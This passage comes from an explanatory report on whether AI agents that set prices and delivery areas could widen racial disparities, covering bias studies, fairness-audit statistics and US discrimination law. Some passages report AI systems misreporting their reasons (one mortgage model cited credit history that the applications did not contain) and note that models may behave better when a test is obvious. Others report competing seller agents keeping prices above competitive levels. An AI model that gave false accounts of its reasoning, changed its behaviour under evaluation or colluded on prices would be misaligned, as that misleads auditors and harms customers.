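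Across 8,373 such pairs, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often. The average gap was 12 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama denied 54.7% of applications with the real tract and 34.0% of the same applications with the white tract. Mistral 7B had almost no gap, at 0.6 points, though it gave more reasons for its denials in minority tracts.

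Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a test of proxy variables, but the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the tract, so the models did not have to infer anyone's race from an address. The experiment shows how the models used demographic data about an area. A company could prevent that by withholding the figure, unless the agent then looked it up. The applications also lacked credit scores and other facts that lenders use, which may have given the tract more influence than it would have in a real decision. All four models were far smaller than those a large lender would probably use.

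Leaving out demographic information does not guarantee a neutral answer. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a study of housing searches, cites a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 recommended different areas to home seekers of different races. Its default recommendations, made without demographic information, most closely resembled those for white home seekers.

### Decisions about people whose group is stated

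In many experiments, researchers tell a model someone's race, gender or nationality, or signal it with a name. These experiments are weaker evidence about delivery and pricing systems, which usually have no such information, but they test whether models consistently favor or disfavor disadvantaged groups.

The evidence so far shows no consistent direction of bias. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models had to choose between people from different countries who wanted the same scarce resource. GPT, Gemini and Claude favored people from poorer countries, such as Ethiopia and Rwanda, while two small open models favored people from the Global North. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on paired emergency scenarios in two languages. Bias occurred mostly when the right priority level was unclear, and its direction for the same demographic category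 could differ between the two languages.

The format of a test can also change its result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among invented people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the racial disparity was $36. The disparity was $121 when the requests also described different situations, so that no single prompt was obviously a test. Both amounts are small, but an audit that used only identical requests would have missed most of the disparity.

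In Lukk's experiment, the cause of a person's hardship mattered about ten times as much as race or gender. The models gave less to people who seemed to be at fault, such as someone fired for drinking. An agent that reads customers' messages or drivers' notes could make the same kind of judgment, which an optimizer that receives only numbers can't. If one neighborhood's residents more often have to explain missed payments or failed deliveries, the agent could give them worse service even if nothing it reads mentions race.

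*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that disparities did not consistently grow as prompts became more elaborate, though some researchers expect them to grow as an agent takes more steps. The study covered 7,909 decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, and used names to signal race and gender. The simplest prompt asked the model to decide directly. Others asked it to reason step by step, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or to say whether it needed more information.

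Only four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a significant difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and names associated with white men scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. However, every decision was a single response, and no model used a tool or received the information it asked for, so the experiment could not test what happens when an agent's early choice of data affects its later steps. Morla and colleagues also say they had too little data to rule out amplification.

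An agent can create demographic information that the company never had. To forecast demand in an unserved area, it might invent typical residents and simulate their choices. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 everyday situations in which simulated people made significantly different choices depending on their stated race, gender or political ideology. In 20 situations that offered both a formal channel, such as an online portal, and an informal one, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. A forecast of online orders based on such characters could underestimate demand in some neighborhoods. The researchers searched for situations that produced differences, so the 506 cases do not show how common the problem is.

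### Several agents at once

Companies may also divide a decision among several agents. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had 20 teams of three models debate whether a person had a high income or was a bad credit risk. The records stated each person's gender. By most measures, the typical team was slightly less biased than its members on their own, but a few teams were much more biased, by up to a factor of ten.

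In one team, the three models' accuracy differed between men and women by 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone, and by more than 13 points after they debated. This increase could be due to chance, because the income test used only 488 people. If a third of them were women and the models were right about 80% of the time, the standard error of each gap would be almost 4 points. The tenfold increases are also less alarming than they sound, because a rise from 0.5 points to 5 would be tenfold. The study is a good reason to test a team as a whole, but not to expect that teams will usually be worse than their members.

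The risk is different when each customer has a separate agent and all the agents compete for the same vans or appointments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such groups with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. One simulation involved a fully booked clinic that had to find room for urgent patients. A case counted as a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

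With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents succeeded in 92.8% of cases when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, but in only 56.9% when the same kind of information arrived over two to five calls. The coordinator's success rate fell much less, from 96.8% to 92.6%. If people with limited English or no regular doctor more often give their information over several calls, separate agents could create a disparity without any demographic data. That link is a guess, because the simulated patients did not belong to such groups. The effect also depends on the model, since separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 did about equally well either way.

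Agents that run on the same model may all make the same choice at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning led agents to make similar choices even when their past experiences differed, which left the group worse off. In one group that mixed agents and people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. If couriers relied on such agents to accept or refuse jobs, one warning about a neighborhood could lead most of them to avoid it at the same time. Couriers who decided for themselves might react less uniformly, and some would still take the work.

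### Prices set by selling agents

The closest test of an agent that sets prices uses abstract customers who have no neighborhoods. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed with three simple programs to sell to 24 simulated customers. The model chose a product and a price for each customer in each round. It was shown which offer won, but not the most the customer would have paid.

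The most successful seller, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976 over the whole game. Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that does not use a language model, earned $1,426. They won almost the same share of sales (67.8% and 66.4%), but Claude made $2.39 per sale and Thompson sampling made $1.17. Claude had become better at judging how much it could charge each customer. Under the markup rule, a seller with that skill would charge more where people have few alternatives. Not every agent had this skill. GPT-5.4 earned only $266 when it answered without reasoning first.

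Agents can also weaken competition between sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that competing language-model sellers can easily keep prices above the competitive level. This could narrow the price gap between neighborhoods. Staples gave its discounts mainly to shoppers near a rival's store. If competing stores' agents stopped undercutting each other, those shoppers might lose their discount and pay the full price like everyone else.

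### Agents that act for buyers

Customers can use agents too. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that a buyer's agent could prevent proxy discrimination by withholding everything a seller might use as a proxy. The agent could shop through its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the purchase to a parcel locker. A seller that doesn't know a buyer's location or history cannot base the price on either.

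This could work for purchases like the Princeton Review's online tutoring, which needs no delivery address. It is much less useful for home delivery and taxi rides, because the company needs the address. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a shipping address or traces left by a device could undo the anonymity. Using a parcel locker would still reveal roughly where the customer lives.

Sellers could also respond by making anonymous buyers pay more. Suppose Staples offers its discount to anyone who proves they live near a rival. Those shoppers have a reason to reveal their location, so Staples can assume that most anonymous buyers live elsewhere and charge them full price. Hiding an address protects people in full-price areas only if enough people in discount areas hide theirs too.

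Mukherjee and Chang also warn that anonymous sales would make discrimination harder to prove, because a plaintiff has to show that the company treated a protected group differently, and these sales leave no record of who belonged to which group. They add that the people most vulnerable to discrimination are the least able to afford such agents. The loss of evidence would be serious for prices that vary between individuals, but less so for prices that vary by area. Bloomberg and ProPublica did not need customer records, because they could compare ZIP codes with census data. Outsiders could still do this for any seller whose prices or service depend on a location that the outsiders can enter themselves.

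An agent that hides information from the seller may still use it against the buyer's wishes. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models the same requests from 32 invented users, some wealthy and others in financial trouble. The agents could look up users' circumstances or read their emails before recommending flights, health insurance or graduate programs. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was only about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones.

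Compared with recommendations made without personal information, these agents recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. Other results are more worrying for inequality. Wealthier users tended to get higher-ranked graduate programs, while poorer users got fully funded ones. In the restaurant study, the places recommended to the richest users cost $13.30 more per purchase than those recommended to the poorest, even when every profile stated the same generous budget. A shopping agent could therefore limit people to choices that a model associates with their income, even if no seller discriminates.

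Priyanshu and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the users' profiles. Hiding financial information almost eliminated the gap in flight prices. This experiment could not test for redundant encoding, however, because the invented users covered every combination of wealth, job, health, life events and neighborhood. Unlike in real life, a user's job or neighborhood gave no clue to their wealth. Hiding less relevant details did not reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. Without information about employment, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew from $122 a month to $171.

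### Instructions and logs

A company can tell an agent to compare service across neighborhoods before it changes a delivery list, and a capable agent could do this without new software. It is less certain that the agent would act on the result, since general instructions to be fair have had mixed effects. In the mortgage experiment, telling the models to ignore the neighborhood cut Llama 3.1's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1.

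Specific instructions have worked better, though in other tasks. A numerical price limit almost eliminated the difference between rich and poor users' flights for most of the capable models. In the clinic simulation, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate for Claude Opus 5's separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. An instruction to keep every neighborhood's service rate above 50% would be closer to these than a request to be unbiased is, but nobody seems to have tested it.

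Agents can also leave a record of what they searched for, which files they opened and what they changed, and this record can expose misconduct. When four AI models reviewed the runs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, at least three of them agreed in 96.5% of cases on whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule.

An agent's stated reasons can be unreliable. One of the mortgage models tended to cite credit history more for minority tracts, although the applications contained no credit information. The shopping agents rarely mentioned that they had passed over a cheaper flight. An auditor would learn more by changing one input and running the agent again than by reading its explanation. This test is easier with a fixed optimizer, which always gives the same answer for the same input, than with an agent whose answers vary from run to run.

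### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could compare an agent and an optimizer in a simulated city, where they would know how many people in each neighborhood want the service, including those who have never been able to order. The simulation could use real street distances, census data and text about each neighborhood. Both systems would start with the same vans, past orders and profit objective, and neither would receive demographic data. Each would then run the service for a simulated year, with demand in each area responding to the service it got.

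Let s be the share of wanted orders that the company serves in a group. The main result would be

effect = (s_white − s_Black) with the agent − (s_white − s_Black) with the optimizer.

If the optimizer served 70% of the orders white residents wanted and 60% of those Black residents wanted, and the agent served 75% and 58%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 17, so the agent's effect would be 7 points. The researchers would make the same calculation for income and for the price of identical trips. They would also have to report profit, because an agent could widen the gap just by being better at the job it was given.

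To find the cause, they could change one condition at a time:

- Replace the neighborhoods' names and descriptions with neutral codes, and block web searches. If the gap shrinks, the agent was using what it had learned or read about the places.
- Let the agent choose the data and rules in some runs, and in others only operate the company's existing optimizer.
- Add a rule that every area must get some service, and compare a profit target that is compatible with it to one that is not.
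- In some runs, require the agent to check service rates by neighborhood before each change.
- Replace the single agent with one for each district, all competing for the same vans.

Researchers could run a stricter version of the mortgage test by swapping the names and descriptions of two neighborhoods with the same distances and true demand, since the prompt would not state who lived there. If the level of service changed with the names, the agent would be treating equally profitable areas differently because of what it associated with them. Those associations could still be about crime or wealth instead of race, so the researchers would need pairs that differed in only one of these respects.

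A language model's answers vary, so each condition needs many runs. If the gap typically varied by 5 percentage points from run to run, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 100 runs of each system. Researchers should also choose their comparisons in advance. Morla and colleagues admit that they mistook noise for bias in an earlier draft of their paper because they compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even with no bias, the spread is about 2.25 times as large as the difference. Because models may behave better when a test is obvious, the task should look like ordinary planning work.

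A company could do part of this with its own data by having an agent propose a delivery list each week, without using it, and comparing the neighborhoods the agent excludes with those its current system excludes. No customer would lose service, but the company would not learn how demand responds when an agent's decisions take effect.

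## How to test a system that holds no demographic data

Researchers who build a simulated city decide who lives in each neighborhood, so they can compare service by race directly. A company that has never recorded its customers' race, perhaps to avoid discriminating, cannot make that comparison for its own prices or delivery areas.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that rules against discrimination often restrict the data needed to test for it. US law, for example, generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages. Companies may also not check for proxies. When Washington, D.C.'s Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking questioned car insurers for its study of premiums, none mentioned checking whether a pricing factor was correlated with race before using it.

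A tester without demographic records can compare areas using census data or guess each customer's race from their name and address. The examples below apply both methods to an invented grocery company that has 2,000 customers and bases its delivery fee only on the neighborhood.

| | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from warehouse | 2 km | 8 km |
| White customers | 800 | 200 |
| Black customers | 200 | 800 |
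| Delivery fee | $4 | $6 |

Black customers pay an average of $5.60 and white customers pay an average of $4.40, a difference of $1.20. The company can't calculate this gap because its records don't include customers' race.

### Comparing areas

Area averages alone can't reliably show which group pays more. Suppose an analyst knows from the census that Riverside is 80% Black and Hilltop 20%, and from the company that fees average $6 in Riverside and $4 in Hilltop. Black customers do pay more on average here, but the same area averages could arise if white customers paid more. For example, suppose Riverside had a $5 standard delivery and a $10 express delivery, and all 800 Black customers there chose standard while all 200 white customers chose express. Riverside's average would still be $6, but across both neighborhoods Black customers would pay an average of $4.80 and white customers $5.20.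 Drawing conclusions about individuals from area averages is called the ecological fallacy.

An analyst who gets the direction of the gap right can still overstate its size by drawing a straight line through the area averages, a common shortcut. Here the fee rises by $2 as the Black share rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line gives a fee $3.33 higher in an all-Black area than in an all-white one, which is nearly three times the true gap between Black and white customers.

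This matters less for a delivery map. If a company treats everyone at an address alike, an analyst can count the residents of each group inside the served area, as Bloomberg did for Amazon. But the count covers residents rather than customers, and as with the Chicago fares, most of the people using a service in a mostly Black area could be white.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

The standard way to guess an individual's race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

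P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, which comes from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area.

Suppose that 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white. If the company's customers are typical of the city, 80% of its Black residents and 20% of its white residents live in Riverside. The probability that a Riverside customer with this surname is Black is therefore

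(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%.

For a Hilltop customer with the same surname, the probability of being Black is 14%. An extended version, BIFSG, also multiplies each group's term by how common the person's first name is in that group. If the Riverside customer's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the probability falls from 73% to 57%.

Both methods assume that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another, and it can fail when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income. Census figures also undercount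 minorities and go out of date as people move.

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group was correct for 81% of them, but it labeled 32% of Black voters as white. Of the people it labeled Black, 22% were white.

### How wrong guesses distort a gap

An analyst can assign each customer to the most likely group or split each customer between groups by probability. In the second method, a customer with a 73% chance of being Black and a 27% chance of being white counts as 0.73 of a Black customer and 0.27 of a white one. Which method works better depends on how the company sets its fees.

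Suppose surnames in the grocery company's city carry no information about race, so BISG gives everyone in Riverside an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in Hilltop a 20% chance. The table compares the company's actual rule with one that charges Black customers $6 and white customers $4 wherever they live.

| Fee depends on | True gap | Gap using most likely race | Gap using split customers |
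|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood | $1.20 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Race | $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.72 |

If the analyst assigns each person their most likely race, everyone in Riverside is labeled Black and everyone in Hilltop white, so the analyst is comparing two neighborhoods. This exaggerates the racial gap if the fee depends on location. If the fee depends on race itself, both methods mix people who pay $4 with people who pay $6, and so understate the gap.

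Inferred race can overstate or understate a gap in real data. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance quotes that varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. Black voters' quotes were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by reported race and $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71. The inferred gap was larger instead because BIFSG tends to assign people to whichever group is most common where they live, and quotes also varied by area. For Hispanic voters, the inferred gap was slightly too small ($3.32 instead of $3.55), so an auditor can't fix the problem by scaling every result down. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) had already derived conditions for errors in each direction when an analyst assigns each person to one group.

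Party registration is more like the second row of the table, because Black and white neighbors often register differently. In North Carolina, Black and white voters' rates of registering as Democrats differ by 54.6 percentage points. McCartan and colleagues found that the most popular BISG method estimated the difference at only 24.1 points, while their own method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.5. BIRDiE compares people in the same area whose surnames imply different probabilities of belonging to each race. Suppose the grocery company charged by race. Riverside customers with a 90% chance of being Black, judging by name and address, paid $5.80 on average, and those with a 10% chance paid $4.20. Extending a straight line through those two averages to 100% and 0% gives the true fees of $6 and $4. The method assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same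 area, so it is unsuitable for a system that uses names.

McCartan and colleagues note that splitting customers is accurate if BISG includes everything the algorithm uses to decide. It therefore suits delivery rules based only on address, provided the census areas are at least as small as the company's zones. If the company also uses order histories, the analyst would have to include them in the race estimates. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help much, since *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that the main error in BISG is probably bias, not random variation.

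### Four tests and what they can prove

Now suppose a trusted third party has supplied every customer's race, so the tester no longer has to guess it, and the company has shared the average cost of its deliveries.

| | White customers | Black customers |
|---|---|---|
| Hilltop | $3.80 | $4.80 |
| Riverside | $5.20 | $6.20 |

The company based its fees on the averages of these costs, which are $4 in Hilltop and $6 in Riverside. Within each neighborhood, a delivery to a Black customer costs $1 more, perhaps because Black customers more often live in buildings where nobody can accept a parcel and the driver has to return.

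| Test | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Black customers pay $1.20 more | There is a disparity, whatever its cause |
| Gap after permitted controls | No gap at equal distance | Customers at the same distance pay the same |
| Change in a variable's coefficient when race is added | Riverside's extra cost falls from $2.00 to $1.40 | Neighborhood partly stood in for race when the company predicted cost |
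| Predicting race from the inputs | Neighborhood gives the right answer for 80% of customers | The inputs could act as a proxy |

The coefficient test is the earlier comparison of two ZIP codes' prices with and without race, and it comes closest to detecting proxy discrimination in the strict sense. Here it attributes $0.60 of Riverside's extra cost to the neighborhood's racial make-up. In general,

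change in coefficient = κ × δ,

where κ is the difference associated with race in the regression that includes it and δ is how much the Black share rises with the variable under test. Here κ is $1.00 and δ is 0.6. As in the earlier mileage example, the result depends on what else the company has recorded. With data on failed deliveries, adding race might change nothing.

The tester has to run the regression on costs rather than fees. A regression of the company's fees on neighborhood gives a coefficient of $2.00 whether or not race is included, because neighborhood already explains the fees perfectly. A company could therefore pass the test on its prices even if it had built them from a proxy. The US Federal Trade Commission used claims costs when it studied credit scores in 2007, but a draft Colorado rule for life insurers applies the test to premiums.

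Predicting race from the inputs is the easiest of the four tests because it requires no data on fees or costs. For the same reason, it can show only that the system could discriminate, not that it does. Guessing that everyone in Riverside is Black and everyone in Hilltop is white would be right 80% of the time even if the company charged every customer $5.

### Why the choice of controls largely decides the answer

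Controlling for distance reduces the grocery company's gap from $1.20 to zero because the gap arises through distance. This result shows only that customers who live equally far from the warehouse pay the same. The company could present it as proof of fairness, but controlling for distance assumes that charging by distance from this warehouse is justified, so the test cannot establish that. Likewise, an insurance audit that controls for credit scores cannot detect what those scores add to Black drivers' premiums.

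Some control variables are partly caused by the system being tested. If poor service has driven customers away from a neighborhood, comparing it with neighborhoods that have equally few orders will hide the harm.

Controlling for a variable can also shrink a measured price gap even if that variable was not used to set the price. In Xin and colleagues' insurance quotes, the Black-white gap by reported race was $2.55 a month with age and gender held constant. Adding controls for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced it to $1.74, although the researchers had used none of the three to construct the quotes. The $1.74 figure compares people in areas with similar economic conditions, so it is not a better estimate of the $2.55 gap. It is useful for separating race from income, but adding the controls does not reduce what anyone pays.

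The Washington department was unusually explicit about its choice of controls. It defined premiums as racially equitable if the difference between racial groups' averages was small enough after accounting for "allowed factors", though it had not yet set a threshold. It would allow a factor if a layperson could follow a plausible explanation of how it affects losses. It would also allow a factor, such as gender, that it did not expect to be strongly correlated with race.

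Controlling for a factor unrelated to race is fairly harmless, because it can explain little of a racial gap. Requiring only that a control be a plausible explanation offers less protection. Distance to a warehouse plausibly explains delivery costs, and controlling for it would erase the grocery company's entire gap.

Testers can limit the problem by choosing the controls before they see the results and publishing the gap with and without each one. They should be careful about crediting a share of the gap to any one control, because when two controls overlap, as distance and income may, the share credited to each depends on which one the tester adds first.

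### A new test of ProPublica's Illinois prices

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied two of these tests to the Illinois car insurance quotes that ProPublica collected. The data contain 31,382 quotes from 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes, all for the same imaginary driver. In the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average premium was 35.5% higher than elsewhere ($482 compared with $356), but insurers' average payouts per car were only 11.6% higher.

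After controlling for those payouts and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that every insurer charged more in minority ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

They argue that the usual way of calculating the uncertainty of such gaps is invalid for pricing algorithms. The standard formula treats differences between actual prices and a regression's predictions as random errors. But a pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer the same quote every time, so these differences arise because the regression is simpler than the algorithm. A more robust formula gave standard errors between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. The correction did not matter much to the second test because the gaps were large enough to be significant either way.

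Huang and Hooker also used equivalence testing, in which an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. In an ordinary significance test, a company passes unless the data show a gap, so a small sample helps it pass. Suppose the grocery company's tolerance is $0.25. An estimated gap of $0.10 passes the equivalence test if the interval runs from $0 to $0.20. If the interval runs from −$0.30 to $0.50, the result is "insufficient information" and the tester needs more data.

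An insurer passed only if its gap was no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio between minority and white areas was between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. Seventeen failed only because of the 5% limit, since their intervals were entirely within the looser limits on the ratio. A regulator that used only the ratio would therefore have passed half of the insurers.

For the coefficient test, Huang and Hooker measured how much the coefficient on payouts changed when they added an indicator for minority ZIP codes. When they treated the two regressions as independent, none of the 34 changes was significant. But both regressions use the same quotes, which means much of the error cancels out when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Accounting for this reduced the standard error by an average of 92%, and all 34 changes became significant. For 16 insurers, the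 change was also more than 10% of the original coefficient, and Huang and Hooker flagged these companies for proxy discrimination.

The flags are weaker evidence than they seem because this test used premiums instead of claims. By the formula above, the change equals the insurer's gap after controls multiplied by the link between payouts and minority ZIP codes. That link is nearly the same for every insurer, so any insurer with a gap must also show a change. In all six of Huang and Hooker's example companies, the change is about 9% of the gap, measured in log premiums. The coefficient test therefore mostly repeats the finding that the gaps exist.

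The 10% cutoff can also produce odd results, because it depends on how closely an insurer's prices follow payouts. It flagged USAA Casualty, which had a $35 gap, but neither of the State Farm companies, which had $92 gaps.

Using a single figure for each insurer also means assuming that its gap is the same size everywhere, but ProPublica had found that most insurers' gaps were much smaller within Chicago. Huang and Hooker describe their results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit, and note that they compared premiums from 2017 with payouts from 2012 to 2014.

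### Searching each variable for pockets of information

Sharma's measure of proxy capacity develops the fourth test. A variable fails if, in the region of its values that best predicts the protected group, the group's share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all customers and B is the strength of evidence that the tester requires. Half of the grocery company's customers are Black, and in Riverside the odds are 4 to 1. Neighborhood therefore fails if B is 3, which gives a threshold of 75%, and passes if B is 19, which gives 95%. The tester has to choose B, and Sharma suggests using variables that lenders have already reviewed and accepted as reference points.

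The formula matters most for small groups. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the customers, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. If the required strength, B, is instead set at 19 for both groups, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37%.

In simulations with 10,000 records, Sharma linked membership in a group to a narrow range of a variable's values. With the strongest link tested, the group made up 91% of the records in the most revealing region. The variable's ordinary correlation with group membership was still only 0.02, so a company that screened its variables by correlation would have missed it.

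Sharma also proposes adjusting a variable that fails the test instead of deleting it. A second model uses the other variables to calculate a correction for each record, which makes the variable less informative about the group. In California census data, education narrowly failed the test for people in the category "some other race", who were concentrated at the lowest levels of schooling. Deleting education slightly reduced the accuracy of a model that predicted high incomes. With most settings, one type of adjustment kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, and reduced the strength of evidence from 3.2 to between 1.2 and 2.4. The settings that hid the group best kept the least accuracy. Upstart, which funded the work, has patents pending on some of these methods.

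Passing this test does not rule out a proxy, because the test examines one variable at a time and misses redundant encoding, in which several variables together reveal group membership. The test is also less reliable when the tester has guessed people's race. If the guesses give members of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%, a region where the group's true share is 95% will appear to have a share of 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate.

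That correction does not work for ZIP codes if customers' race was guessed from their addresses. In the example where surnames reveal nothing, BISG would give every Riverside customer an 80% chance of being Black even if all of them were white. The test would then measure the racial make-up of the neighborhood in the census rather than that of the company's customers. To test ZIP code, the variable that matters most to it, a delivery company would have to ask at least a sample of its customers for their race.

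## What the law forbids

Even a well-measured racial gap in prices or delivery service may be lawful. Its legality depends on whether a discrimination statute covers the decision and whether that statute requires proof that somebody meant to discriminate.

### Treatment and impact

*Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It includes masking, which is using a neutral criterion to hide intentional discrimination. For example, a manager who excludes a ZIP code to avoid Black customers is discriminating intentionally even if the company's software holds no data on race. Knowing about a disparity does not by itself amount to intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had chosen a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in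 spite of" it.

*Disparate impact* does not require intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer.

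Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, in 1991. A claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
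3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less effect on the group.

The opinion adds that the alternative must be "equally effective", a phrase it inserts in brackets when quoting the statute. An alternative that costs the employer slightly more might therefore not qualify.

The first step is difficult because workers must identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, as the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Congress later overturned another part of that decision but kept this requirement, with an exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be separated. A complex pricing model might qualify for that exception.

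A neutral rule can prompt legal action, as happened in a lending case. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* describes a California bank that had set a $400,000 minimum for certain mortgages. The Justice Department said the minimum led to too few loans for Black and Hispanic borrowers, and the bank settled in 2012. A minimum order for grocery delivery could have a similar effect.

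### Which decisions federal law covers

| Decision | Main federal law | Liability without intent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | Yes, by statute |
| Selling, renting or financing homes | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Other lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Rejected by a federal rule that is being challenged in court |
| Federally funded services, such as hospitals and transit | Title VI | No private claims, and several agencies have deleted their rules |
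| Broadband | Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act | Rejected by a federal appeals court |
| Restaurant service | Title II | Unsettled |
| Shop deliveries and ride-hailing fares | Section 1981 | No |

No federal law clearly prohibits racially uneven retail delivery or fares when nobody intended the difference. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including purchases and rides. But the Supreme Court held in 1982 that it covers only intentional discrimination, and in 2020 that the plaintiff must show the outcome would have been different if not for race.

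Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers restaurants, hotels, gas stations and places of entertainment, but not ordinary shops. A restaurant's delivery area might therefore fall under it. Courts have not settled whether Title II allows disparate-impact claims, and a federal appeals court declined to decide the question in *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, once treated discrimination as an "unfair" business practice, which is illegal for most companies whatever they sell. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* describes a case settled in 2022, in which the agency accused a car dealer of charging Black and Latino customers higher financing costs and fees. The same theory might have applied to delivery fees or fares, but the FTC abandoned it on August 7, 2026.

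### The federal retreat since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. Bradley's *From Order to Regulation* (2026) says the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the attorney general to list the rules that should change. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order has worked through agencies' regulations and the cases they choose to pursue.

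Title VI prohibits discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under Title VI over disparate impact, so enforcement depended on agencies. The Justice Department acted first, deleting disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025 without asking for public comment, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes. The Interior Department did the same in May 2026, and the Transportation Department announced a similar change in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July.

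The Department of Health and Human Services removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations on July 24, with immediate effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). Title VI covers most hospitals because they receive federal money, but the department would now need evidence of intentional discrimination to act under it against a system like the one that ranked patients by predicted spending.

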